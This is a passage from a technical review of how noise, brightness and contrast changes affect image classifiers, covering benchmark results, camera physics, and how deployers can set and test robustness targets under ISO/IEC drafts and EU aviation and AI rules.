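The two specialised networks are Saikia and colleagues' own method. Starting from AugMix and DeepAugment, they added the smoothing penalty to one network and trained it further on Gaussian noise and blur. They trained the other further on contrast changes, then averaged the two networks' probabilities to get the final answer. Error rates on noise and contrast are low partly because the networks were trained on the benchmark's own corruptions. Among corruptions the networks had not trained on, the error rate fell by about 3 points on brightness but barely changed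 on fog. Errors increased by about 12% on motion blur and 8% on zoom blur.

Splitting the work between two networks may not be necessary, since a single network can apparently learn to handle both noise and low contrast if its training includes both. On the 100-category subset, a pair of networks each trained on noise, blur and contrast had an average error rate of 29.0% over all corruptions. A pair with one specialist in noise and blur and one in contrast averaged 28.4%. The smoothing penalty brought a larger gain, to 25.9%.

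### Adjusting the network to the pictures it receives

Schneider and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 that needs no new training. Batch normalisation adjusts each filter's output using stored averages and standard deviations from the training pictures. These values may be wrong for corrupted pictures, so the method recalculates them from a set of those pictures, without using labels.

When Saikia and colleagues applied this to an ordinary ResNet-50, its average corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7% to 62.2% of AlexNet's, and for their own pair of networks it fell from 47.9% to 41.2%. Training and later adjustment therefore help partly in different ways. These figures are averages over all 15 corruptions, so they don't separate noise, brightness and contrast.

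Normalising filter outputs should help more against changes in contrast and brightness than against noise, for the same reason as when software normalises the picture itself. Suppose a filter's output has a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, and noise adds random variation with a standard deviation of 2. The total standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. Dividing by this total reduces the useful part to 0.45 and the noise to 0.89. The output is back in its usual range, which may help later layers, but the noise is still twice as strong as the useful part.

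The correction for contrast is exact only for filters whose weights add up to zero or for scaling towards a fixed grey. It also assumes that all the pictures have the same corruption, so if a batch mixes foggy and clear scenes, the recalculated numbers will suit neither.

### Recent methods report mostly averages

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to make a network more robust by changing the filters in its first layers. Early in training, their method keeps the filters whose outputs change least when a picture is corrupted, and replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of the ones it kept. A ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.7%, and to 46.3% with stronger augmentation. Without the stronger augmentation, accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.2 points.

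In related work, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), the same group found that a network's first layers are least sensitive to corruption early in training. Freezing these layers early raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting them to an earlier state partway through training raised it to 43.1%.

These averages don't show whether the trade-off between noise and contrast persists. Yin and colleagues' noise training raised average accuracy over the CIFAR-10 corruptions from 77.3% to 82.9%, even though accuracy on contrast fell by 25 points. An average gain of 3 or 4 points could likewise hide a large drop in accuracy on contrast.

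Tests on real street scenes offer some indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues applied *Suppress and Diversify* to six networks that assign a category to every pixel, and measured how well the predicted areas overlapped with the true ones. In fog, overlap improved for five networks and stayed the same for the sixth, with no sign of the loss that noise training causes on artificial fog. At night, when pictures are both dark and noisy, overlap improved for four networks and fell for two.

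## Particular fields and real cameras: where the order changes

On everyday photographs, noise usually does the most harm and brightness the least, but the order differs for some networks built for narrower tasks. Brightening did the most damage on average to a network that recognises crop diseases, and loss of contrast did the most damage to one that reads handwriting. The training pictures and how strongly each change was applied probably explain much of this difference. Real cameras complicate the order further, because poor light changes brightness, contrast and noise at the same time.

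### Crop diseases photographed in steady light

In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) present a small network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, three vegetables grown in Bangladesh. It sorts photographs into 12 classes and got 99.57% of 1,870 unaltered test pictures right. The table shows how the network performed when they altered the pictures at five severities.

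| Change | Average loss in percentage points | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening | 43.2 | 23.9% |
| Noise | 36.2 | 20.2% |
| Darkening | 33.7 | 23.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 9.2 | 64.1% |
| JPEG compression | 7.7 | 67.8% |

Brightening does the most damage on average, but at severity 5 noise leaves the lowest accuracy. Brightening lowers accuracy to 90.2% at severity 1, while noise still leaves it at 97.1% at severity 2. Accuracy under noise then falls to 67.3% at severity 3 and to about 34% at severity 4, a figure inferred from the average. Mandal and colleagues don't give the strengths behind the severity numbers, and a scale with stronger noise at the first two levels could have made noise the most damaging on average.

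The choice of scale is less likely to explain why brightening does so much harm. ImageNet-C's brightening lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 8 points. Unless the settings here were far stronger, this network is unusually sensitive to brightness.

A likely reason is that brightness varied little in its training pictures. Mandal and colleagues photographed the plants under controlled lighting that kept out direct sunlight, then evened out the brightness between sessions. During training they varied rotation, position, size and contrast (by up to 10%), but not brightness or noise. Because the network never saw the same leaf lighter or darker, it was not trained to ignore brightness. The researchers blame the steady lighting for the weakness to both noise and brightness. It explains the brightness result better than the noise result, because ordinary ImageNet networks train on photographs that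 vary widely in brightness but not on heavy noise. Mandal and colleagues have not yet retrained the network with varied brightness, which would test the explanation.

The task may also help explain why brightening did more harm than darkening. Some of the diseases show up as white mould, mildew or yellowing, and brightening can turn pale healthy tissue and pale diseased tissue the same white.

The problem did not show up in accuracy on clean pictures. In a separate experiment, removing all augmentation raised that accuracy by 0.16 points, or three more pictures classified correctly. Augmentation looks useless when the test pictures were taken in the same steady light as the training pictures. Mandal and colleagues kept the augmentation because farmers will use the network outdoors.

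A study of mango leaves shows that brightness isn't always the main threat to networks that classify leaf disease. In *From Code to Field*, De Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) used an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code to apply 19 corruptions to 4,000 pictures in eight classes. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if a network finds every picture of a class and never gives that label to a picture from another class. The scores in the table are averages over classes and severities.

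| Network | Brightness | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Worst of the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | impulse noise |
| ResNet-101 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.31 | shot noise |
| VGG-16 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 | frost |
| Xception | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | impulse noise |
| LCNN | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.51 | contrast |

Brightness harms all five networks less than contrast or noise does. Whether contrast or noise does more harm depends on the network. LCNN, a small network designed for mango leaves, has the best score of the five under Gaussian noise but does worst of all on low contrast.

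LCNN's other results suggest why. It scores 0.99 on pixelated images and 0.93 under zoom blur, so it apparently needs little fine detail, but only 0.46 when colours become more or less vivid and 0.33 in fog. It probably relies on colour and tone over large areas, which noise hardly affects and low contrast weakens. Training on noise produced a similar trade-off in experiments by Yin and colleagues.

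The architecture may not be the cause, though, because the other four networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while LCNN was trained only on mango leaves. The robustness scores are also probably too high, because de Andrade and colleagues corrupted all 4,000 pictures, including the roughly 80% whose clean versions were used for training. LCNN's clean accuracy was 97% on pictures held back from training but 99.5% on the set used for the robustness scores.

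### Two handwriting readers with opposite weaknesses

In *Barnamala* (2026), Thapa and Karki compare two networks that classify handwritten characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. Their own network, Barnamala, has 1.1 million parameters, while MallaNet, an earlier design they rebuilt for the comparison, has 17.3 million. Both classify 32 × 32 greyscale images into 46 characters, so guessing would give about 2% accuracy. Accuracy on altered images is the average over five severities.

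| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnamala | 99.75% | 54.7% | 97.0% | 75.5% |
| MallaNet | 99.71% | 66.9% | 37.6% | 11.5% |

Contrast loss is by far the greatest threat to MallaNet, while noise is the greatest threat to Barnamala. The overall averages, 75.7% for Barnamala and 38.7% for MallaNet, don't show this difference. Thapa and Karki point out that someone with a noisy scanner who chose by the average would pick the network that handles noise worse.

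They suggest that MallaNet fails at low contrast because of its fixed input normalisation, which subtracts 0.5 from every pixel and divides by 0.5. The idea has some merit. Suppose the ink is white (1), the paper is black (0) and the average pixel value is 0.2. At a contrast factor of 0.15, the strongest setting in ImageNet-C for small pictures, the paper becomes 0.17 and the ink 0.32. After normalisation, paper and ink enter the network as −0.66 and −0.36 instead of −1 and 1. The ink is now negative, which never happened in training.

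But a fixed normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because the difference between ink and paper still shrinks to 15% of its original size whichever two numbers it uses. Only a normalisation calculated from each picture would restore that difference, and Thapa and Karki don't describe Barnamala's as doing that. They tested each network with the same normalisation it was trained with. A network's first layer could also learn weights and constants that cancel out the choice of fixed numbers, except at the picture's edges, so the choice matters mainly through its effect on what the network learns.

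Normalisation doesn't explain MallaNet's low accuracy under blur either, because blur leaves a picture's average almost unchanged. Thapa and Karki attribute the low accuracy to an unusual layer design. A simpler possibility is that MallaNet responds only to strong differences between ink and paper. It would then miss thin strokes weakened by blur or low contrast, but ignoring weak differences would help it against noise. Retraining MallaNet with Barnamala's normalisation would help to separate these explanations.

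### Outlining objects and steering a car

Noise again does much more harm than brightness or contrast in *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026), a benchmark for networks that outline camouflaged animals and other objects that blend into their surroundings. It uses the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas. These are averages over five severities:

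| Network | Clean | Darkening | Contrast | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.731 | 0.729 | 0.566 |
| ZoomNet | 0.699 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.531 |
| PFNet | 0.681 | 0.649 | 0.646 | 0.477 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.566 |

The noise ranged from σ = 0.03 to 0.16, so even the strongest was below ImageNet-C's severity 3. The strongest darkening multiplied pixel values by 0.3, which lowers a mid-grey pixel by 0.35. As in ImageNet-C, noise did more harm even though it changed pixel values less.

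Lower contrast weakens a camouflaged object and its background by the same factor, so even the faint differences between them remain, whereas noise hides those differences. Sayem also credits batch normalisation, but its stored averages don't adjust to a darker picture. Sayem's own network, RobustCODLite, was trained on all eight of the benchmark's corruptions, and Gaussian noise still hurts it most. Some statements in the paper's text don't match its tables, so small differences between networks are unreliable, but every network loses at least 12 points to noise and at most 4 to darkening.

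Two driver-assistance networks gave different orders in the same study. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and another, DAVE-2, that steers a car and controls its speed. They set the maximum strength of each change at the last setting where they could still understand the scene, then divided the range into five steps. This roughly matches the changes by human vision.

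For street scenes, the table shows the overlap between predicted and true areas, on a scale from 0 to 1. For DAVE-2, it shows the share of successful drives in two simulators. Each percentage for altered pictures comes from 50 drives, one on each of ten roads at each of five strengths of alteration.

| Change | Street scenes, average | Street scenes, worst strength | Driving, Udacity | Driving, Donkey Car |
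|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 0.23 | 86% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 0.21 | 96% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 0.65 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 | 90% | 52% |

On street scenes, noise does severe damage, while changes in brightness and contrast do almost none. In the Udacity simulator, Gaussian noise caused seven failures, contrast five and brightness four, which is too close to rank them. In Donkey Car, contrast caused 24 failures and Gaussian noise one. The contrast change here increases the difference between light and dark, so the result doesn't show that DAVE-2 would fail in haze, which reduces that difference.

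Noise may do less harm in driving because the network makes a new decision for every frame, 20 or 30 times a second. If each frame has fresh noise, the steering errors partly cancel. A change in contrast stays the same from frame to frame, so it can keep pulling the car the same way. The Udacity results fit this idea. Under Gaussian noise the car swerved within its lane far more than under contrast changes, yet five of its seven failures were timeouts and only two were from leaving the road. In Donkey Car, 17 of the 24 contrast failures were cars leaving the road. The idea doesn't explain why contrast changes did so much less harm in Udacity, where the network had the same design as in Donkey Car but different training pictures.

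Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained DAVE-2 further on altered pictures from new roads. Its success rate in Udacity's simulated moonlight and starlight rose from 21% to 78%. Part of the gain came from the extra roads, since success in normal light also rose, from 64% to 78%. The simulated nights changed only the scene's lighting, whereas a real camera at night would also produce a noisier picture.

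### Why darkness changes all three at once

Suppose a fully white pixel collects 1,000 photons in good light. In the scene are a light patch, whose pixels collect 800 photons each, and a dark patch, whose pixels collect 200. Besides shot noise, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average count, the camera's electronics add a random error with a standard deviation of 5 photons. If the two patches collect N₁ and N₂ photons per pixel, the difference between a light pixel and a dark one has a standard deviation of

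√(N₁ + N₂ + 2 × 5²)

The table shows the result when the light drops to a twentieth of its original level. Pixel values range from 0 to 1 and are proportional to the light.

| Capture | Light patch | Dark patch | Difference | Noise in the difference | Difference ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.032 | 18.5 |
| A twentieth of the light | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 3 |
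| Same, signal amplified 20 times | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 3 |
| Same, exposure 20 times as long | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.032 | 18.5 |

If the camera's settings stay the same, the picture gets darker and loses contrast. The noise shrinks in absolute terms but grows about sixfold relative to the difference between the patches. Amplifying the signal restores brightness and contrast but makes the noise plainly visible. The camera's settings determine whether a classifier receives a dark, flat picture or a bright, noisy one of the same scene.

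The longer exposure in the last row seems to solve the problem only if nothing moves. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawback of each of the three main camera settings. A higher ISO, which makes the sensor more sensitive, can add noise. A slower shutter collects more light but blurs movement, and a wider aperture (lens opening) lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus.

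Testing darkness and noise separately misses their combined effect. If a tester darkens a clean daylight photograph until its patches have the values in the second row, the difference between the patches is still 18.5 times the noise, compared with 3 times in a real dark photograph. Adding the dark photograph's noise, which is less than 0.01 per pixel, to a daylight photograph would also look harmless. A classifier could therefore pass both tests and still fail on photographs taken at dusk. The Airbus study found a similar effect when it combined noise with brightness shifts.

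Ordinary image files also differ from the table because cameras apply a tone curve that lightens dark areas, roughly by raising each value to the power 1/2.2. Cutting the light to a twentieth therefore multiplies the values in the file by about 0.26, which scales contrast towards black. The usual brightness shift imitates this poorly. Cameras also reduce noise before saving the file, so the remaining noise may no longer be independent from pixel to pixel.

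One way to imitate these steps more closely is to alter the raw sensor data before the camera processes it. Most earlier robustness benchmarks altered finished pictures, but *RAW-Adapter* (2025) includes one that alters the raw data to simulate changes in lighting, weather, blur and sensor noise. The benchmark tests how well models find objects and label pixels.

### Photographing the test pictures again

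Baek and colleagues used a real camera to build their dataset, ImageNet-ES. They showed 2,000 photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. They used automatic exposure and many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, which gave 202,000 pictures. Some had lost so much detail that no classifier could be expected to recognise them.

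Training on such captures together with the usual digital augmentation made networks more robust on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C, so the captures seem to contain useful variation that digital changes lack. With good camera settings, EfficientNet, a fairly small network, also performed about as well as much larger ones. The best settings for a network weren't always the ones that produced the best-looking images for people.

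ImageNet-ES can't be used to rank noise, brightness and contrast, because each camera setting changes more than one of them. It is also a limited test of room lighting, because its photos show pictures on a screen. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) points out that a screen gives off its own light. Switching off the lamps therefore doesn't darken the picture as it would darken a real object. The lamps probably lower contrast instead, because their reflected light lightens the dark areas of the screen.

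*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) presents a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 captures of printed pictures, which only reflect light, under six kinds of lighting. It also presents Lens, a method that chooses the camera settings at which the classifier is most confident. Lens appeared to be much better than automatic exposure on these captures.

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) checked this by printing and photographing 20 of the pictures again at two print sizes, each with and without zoom, under five settings of a studio lamp, from 1% to 100%. The table gives accuracy averaged over lighting levels and 12 versions of 11 networks, which chose among 200 categories.

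| Captures | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best single manual setting | Average manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 19.8% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 31.2% |
| Small print, zoomed | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 37.4% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 56.4% |
| Large print, zoomed | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 58.9% |

Lens lost its advantage in all four new sets. Print size alone changed accuracy under automatic exposure by 32 points, more than many ImageNet-C corruptions do. A low score on photographed prints may therefore be due more to the prints than to the light. The original captures with automatic exposure were also noticeably darker and blurrier than the new ones.

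Confidence may also be a poor way to choose settings, since Geirhos and colleagues found that networks can become more certain as noise increases. But good settings can still help. When Yuan and colleagues picked in hindsight the best of the 27 manual settings for each picture and network, accuracy on the large prints rose to 94.7% without zoom, although some of that gain is due to luck, since each network had 27 tries at each picture.

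The "best single manual setting" column is the most useful for judging brightness, because the camera kept the same exposure at all five lighting levels and so couldn't compensate for dim light. On the large prints without zoom, accuracy still averaged 86.7%. To reach that average, the networks must have been right at least 33% of the time at the 1% level, even if they were perfect at the four brighter levels. Guessing would give 0.5%, so these networks could still recognise some pictures in very dim light. But four of the five levels lie between 20% and 100%, so the average is weak evidence of how accuracy changes as light gradually fades, and 20 pictures are a small sample.

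Yuan and colleagues also photographed scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars under three kinds of lighting. Lens again had no overall advantage, but each network classified only 12 combinations of object and lighting, so a single answer changed its score by 8 points.

Automatic exposure can make a network look robust when the camera has compensated for most of the change in light. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes tests of four control programs for a robot arm before and after that drop. The pictures and camera settings suggest that automatic exposure compensated for much of it, but the tests didn't include a comparison with exposure locked. Matching the original light level didn't guarantee matching pictures, since those taken in normal light differed more in colour from the training recordings than those taken in low light did.

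## Choosing robustness targets for a deployed classifier

A camera's settings affect how much noise, brightness change and contrast loss reach the classifier, so deployers should set robustness targets for the camera and the network together. A usable target specifies a kind of change, the range of strengths the system must handle, and the largest accuracy loss the deployer will accept over that range.

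Deployers should set these limits before testing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft international standard on statistical testing, requires developers to specify at the start of a project which changes the system must withstand and how strong those changes may be. They must also fix and justify their thresholds before the assessment. Otherwise they could choose a threshold that the finished network already meets.

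### Measuring the ranges at the camera

Operating conditions for an aircraft taxiing at an airport might include low sun, dusk, haze, rain and floodlights. Developers can break these conditions down into changes to the image. They can also use failures in service to identify changes that nobody had listed.

He, Yu and colleagues, in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, found such a failure in a flight simulator. They tested a network that uses pictures from a wing-mounted camera to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. It had learned from pictures set at 9 a.m. In clear weather it worked well until about 1 p.m., though its success rate was lower in the early morning, when the pictures were darker. After 1 p.m. the rate dropped sharply, apparently because the wing cast a shadow on the runway. Tests that only made the whole picture lighter or darker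 would have missed this drop.

The next step is to measure how strong each change gets in the images that enter the network, after the camera's processing and any resizing. For brightness and contrast, a white patch and a black patch in view of the camera are enough. Suppose they measure 0.9 and 0.1 in good light, and 0.7 and 0.4 in haze. The difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3, so the contrast factor is 0.375. With μ = 0.5, that factor alone would put the patches at 0.65 and 0.35. The measured values are both 0.05 higher, so the haze also includes a brightness shift of +0.05.

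To measure noise, the deployer can photograph a still scene twice with the same settings and subtract one picture from the other. The scene cancels out, and the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times σ. Faulty pixels that look the same in both pictures also cancel, so they need a separate check. The deployer should repeat the measurement at several light levels, because cameras amplify the signal in the dark.

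The range doesn't have to include the most extreme frame ever recorded, but the system needs a fallback for frames outside the range, such as handing over to a person. Even if the range covers 99.9% of frames, a camera that takes 25 frames a second will produce about 90 an hour that fall outside it.

### How often each change occurs

The change that does most harm to a single picture need not cause the most errors in service. On ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise adds about 47.0 percentage points to ResNet-50's error rate, contrast loss adds 36.7 and brightening adds 8.3. Suppose that 1% of a camera's frames are noisy, 3% have low contrast and 20% are too bright, with no overlap. These shares are invented, and a deployer would replace them with measured ones. The effect on the overall error rate is

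extra error = share of frames affected × error added on those frames

Noise therefore adds 0.47 points overall, contrast loss adds 1.10, and brightening adds 1.66. Noise would have to affect about 3.5% of the frames to cause as many errors as brightening.

The order can change again if some errors are more serious than others. Suppose missing a person has a weight of 50 and any other mistake has a weight of 1. Suppose missed people make up 20% of the extra errors under noise, 5% under low contrast and 2% under brightening. The average extra error under noise then has a weight of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8.

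| Change | Extra errors per 10,000 frames | Average cost of an error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47 | 10.8 | 508 |
| Contrast loss | 110 | 3.45 | 380 |
| Brightening | 166 | 1.98 | 329 |

Noise now has the highest total penalty and brightening the lowest. If the penalty for missing a person is only 10 units, the totals are 132 for noise, 160 for contrast loss and 196 for brightening, so brightening has the highest total again. Noise overtakes brightening once the penalty for missing a person reaches about 21 units.

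The calculation uses averages over ImageNet-C's five severities. If most of the bright frames are only slightly too bright, the estimate of 8.3 points is too high. A deployer should measure the added error at the strengths the camera produces and weight each strength by how often it occurs.

When the system combines several frames into one decision, the target should limit wrong decisions rather than wrong frames, because counting single frames can also mislead. If each of five frames has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Noise that changes from frame to frame may come close to this, but low sun may cause the same mistake in all five, in which case a majority vote doesn't help.

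### Thresholds for each family

A limit on the overall error rate is not enough, because a rare change hardly affects that rate. Suppose the deployer lets each change add at most 0.5 points overall. With the invented shares, brightening may then add 2.5 points on the frames it affects, contrast loss 16.7 and noise 50. ResNet-50 would meet this limit for noise even though it gets 70.9% of the noisy pictures wrong. The deployer therefore also needs a limit for each family regardless of how rare the change is, such as 10 added points on the affected frames. Human tolerance can help set this limit if people can do the same task.

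Averaged benchmark scores can also hide poor accuracy on one family of corruptions. Of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, three are noise, one is contrast and one is brightness. If a training method raises accuracy by 10 points on each kind of noise and lowers it by 30 points on contrast, the average stays the same.

Separate thresholds make sense within a family as well, since a network that handles one kind of noise may fail on another. In an example in ISO/IEC's draft, Gaussian and uniform noise are separate parts of the test set.

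The threshold can limit either the drop in accuracy or the share of tests that fail. If a test fails whenever the predicted label changes, these measures can differ greatly. Suppose a change in brightness makes 5% of the pictures newly wrong and another 5% newly right. Accuracy hasn't dropped, but the classifier has changed its answer on 10% of the pictures. In a safety system, that is a reason to look more closely at the new errors.

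### Combinations

The draft standard requires testing each change separately, whenever possible, and then testing meaningful combinations. Tests of an aircraft steering network by He and colleagues show why separate limits are not enough. The researchers varied the camera's brightness and contrast settings together and recorded how far the aircraft strayed from the centre line during runs of 1,500 pictures. The boundary between good and bad performance was not a straight line, so a designer could not have worked it out from one limit for brightness and another for contrast.

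In one of the runs plotted as failures, the aircraft had run out of fuel at the start of the runway, which had nothing to do with vision. Testers should check the cause of each failure before counting it against the network.

Distance from the centre line is also a better basis for a threshold than the network's numerical error, because it measures how the error affects the aircraft's path. In the experiment with different times of day, a run counted as a success if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the line.

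Testing every combination of noise, brightness and contrast takes 125 tests at five strengths each and 1,000 at ten. Software from He et al. reduces this work by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and choosing the next tests near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe runs. Knowing the camera's settings narrows the choice further, because they determine whether dusk produces dark, flat pictures or bright, noisy ones. The deployer needs to test whichever combination the camera produces.

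### Worst-case noise or realistic ranges

One policy is to defend against worst-case noise and rely on that defence for all other changes. It covers any change that moves no pixel by more than the chosen limit in total, including brightness shifts, contrast changes, soft shadows, compression errors and unanticipated combinations. It also requires no assumptions about the weather or about whether someone is tampering with the images.

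This policy works only when the limit is small. To cover brightening by 0.3, the limit for worst-case noise must also be 0.3. If two pictures of different classes have all their pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, an attacker can turn every pixel in both into 0.5 within that limit. The pictures are then identical, so no classifier can get both right. At a limit of 0.5, the same is true of every pair of pictures. Better networks and faster verifiers can't change this, so robustness to worst-case noise can't serve as a general defence against large changes in lighting.

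Robustness proofs give little protection at the limits networks can meet today. Barely 1% of the Airbus pictures had a proof at a limit of 0.1. Training against worst-case noise can also make low contrast more harmful.

The other policy is to test the ranges measured at the camera. These tests can include a brightness shift of 0.3, and they concentrate on changes that really occur, but they miss any change that nobody thought to list. He and colleagues imitated dirt on the lens by placing a black square, 10 pixels wide, on the picture. In most positions it made little difference, but near the horizon and the aircraft's front wheel it badly disturbed the steering. No test of noise, brightness and contrast would include that square. A small limit on worst-case noise, such as 0.1, wouldn't cover it either, because a light pixel that turns black changes by far more than that.

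The choice should depend mainly on who can alter the pictures. If outsiders can send image files to the classifier, worst-case noise is a realistic threat and needs its own target. If nobody can get between the camera and the network, the measured ranges should decide whether the classifier is good enough. A proof that the classifier withstands weak worst-case noise is still useful in that case, because it covers small changes the testers didn't think of.

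### Proof or sampling

Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the formal-methods part of the same series. Deployers rarely have the resources to prove robustness to every threat, and for some threats a proof would not establish what they need to know.

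Robustness to uniform changes of brightness or contrast is the easiest to prove, because the classifier can be run at every setting that an image file can represent. Proving robustness to either change combined with noise requires a verifier, which limits the classifier to a fairly small network.

Sampling suits sensor noise because strong enough noise will always include some harmful pattern, and the deployer needs to know how often one occurs. If 299 independent tests produce no failure, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Multi-level splitting, one of the methods that ISO/IEC's draft mentions for rare failures, can reduce that number. The tester keeps the noise patterns that come closest to causing a failure, varies them and repeats the process. If one pattern in 20 gets through each of three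 stages, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 8,000, but the tester never had to find anything rarer than 1 in 20 at any stage.

A proof of robustness holds only for the picture that the verifier started from, so the deployer still needs to test a sample of pictures. If 299 randomly chosen pictures all keep their labels at every brightness shift in the range, the deployer can be 95% confident that more than 99% of pictures from the same source would too. Neighbouring video frames are too similar to count as separate pictures in this sample.

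For an invented runway camera, the targets might look like this:

| Change | Range | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.25 to +0.30 | 97% of pictures keep their label at every shift | check of every grey level |
| Contrast | factor 0.35 to 1.2 | 95% keep their label at every factor | check of every setting, or verifier |
| Sensor noise | σ up to 0.04 | at most 5 points of accuracy lost | random tests |
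| Dusk | recorded at the camera | at most 10 points lost | real pictures |
| Tampering | worst-case noise up to 0.01 | 90% keep their label | verifier, or search if the network is too large |

The requirements in the first two rows are stricter than they may look, because a single harmful setting in the range counts as a failure. Limiting the average loss over the brightness range to 3 points would be much easier.

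### Reducing the change before it reaches the network

If a classifier misses a robustness target, engineers can retrain it or reduce the change in the image before the network receives it. Each way of reducing the change has side effects.

Longer exposure is the best remedy for darkness, but it blurs anything that moves. If a vehicle crosses the picture at 200 pixels a second, an exposure of 0.01 seconds blurs it over 2 pixels, and an exposure of 0.2 seconds blurs it over 40. Automatic exposure can also adjust to the wrong part of the scene. A bright sky makes the camera shorten the exposure, which leaves a dark vehicle on the ground even darker. Measuring light only where objects appear in the picture avoids this, but the sky may then turn completely white.

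Denoising can help if noise is the main problem. Averaging four frames halves independent noise, but a moving object then appears in four places. Single-frame denoisers avoid this but may remove fine detail, as one did on ImageNet-C. It may be better to switch the denoiser on only when the measured noise is strong, or to train the classifier on denoised pictures.

Normalising each picture by its own average and standard deviation corrects for uniform changes in brightness and contrast, but it works badly on pictures with nothing in them. A picture of empty tarmac may have a standard deviation of only 0.02, nearly all of it noise. Dividing by 0.02 makes that noise as strong as a clear object in another picture, and the classifier may report an object that isn't there. Engineers can prevent this by never dividing by less than 0.1, say, but faint objects in haze then stay faint. A bright lamp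 in one corner causes a different problem. It raises both the average and the standard deviation, which makes everything else darker and flatter after normalisation.

Elboher and colleagues think engineers can partly control sensor noise. This is reasonable for noise from the camera's electronics, but less so for shot noise, which depends on how much light the scene provides.

The system can also hand over to a person. Under ISO/IEC's draft, such organisational measures count as a way to achieve robustness. The system then needs a detector for images it can't handle, and the detector needs its own targets. Suppose it catches 95% of the noisy frames and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 frames are noisy, it flags 95 of them along with 198 usable frames. About two thirds of the alarms are false, and people may soon start to ignore them.

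All tests should run on the complete system, with every remedy switched on. Moving a network to lower-precision hardware can affect its robustness, so the draft recommends checking the thresholds again afterwards. Once the system is in use, its operators must regularly collect new data and test against the same thresholds, more often if the risks are high.

### What official texts require

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers faults and errors separately from attacks, which include inputs designed to make a model fail. This roughly matches the distinction between realistic ranges and worst-case noise. But the article gives no numbers for noise, brightness or contrast.

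High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts, and systems for listed sensitive uses, such as some kinds of biometric identification. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations phased in. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

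Article 15 applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now writing those rules. Its plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, covers aircraft design and maintenance, flight operations, drones, crew licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes.

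EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). A classifier that only points out runway objects to pilots would presumably be Level 1. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to adapt this general framework to the separate fields of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Because the first proposal is meant for so many kinds of system, it seems unlikely to set limits on camera noise.

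EASA also publishes guidance as concept papers. Issue 2 appeared in March 2024, and Proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation with little or no human involvement, followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

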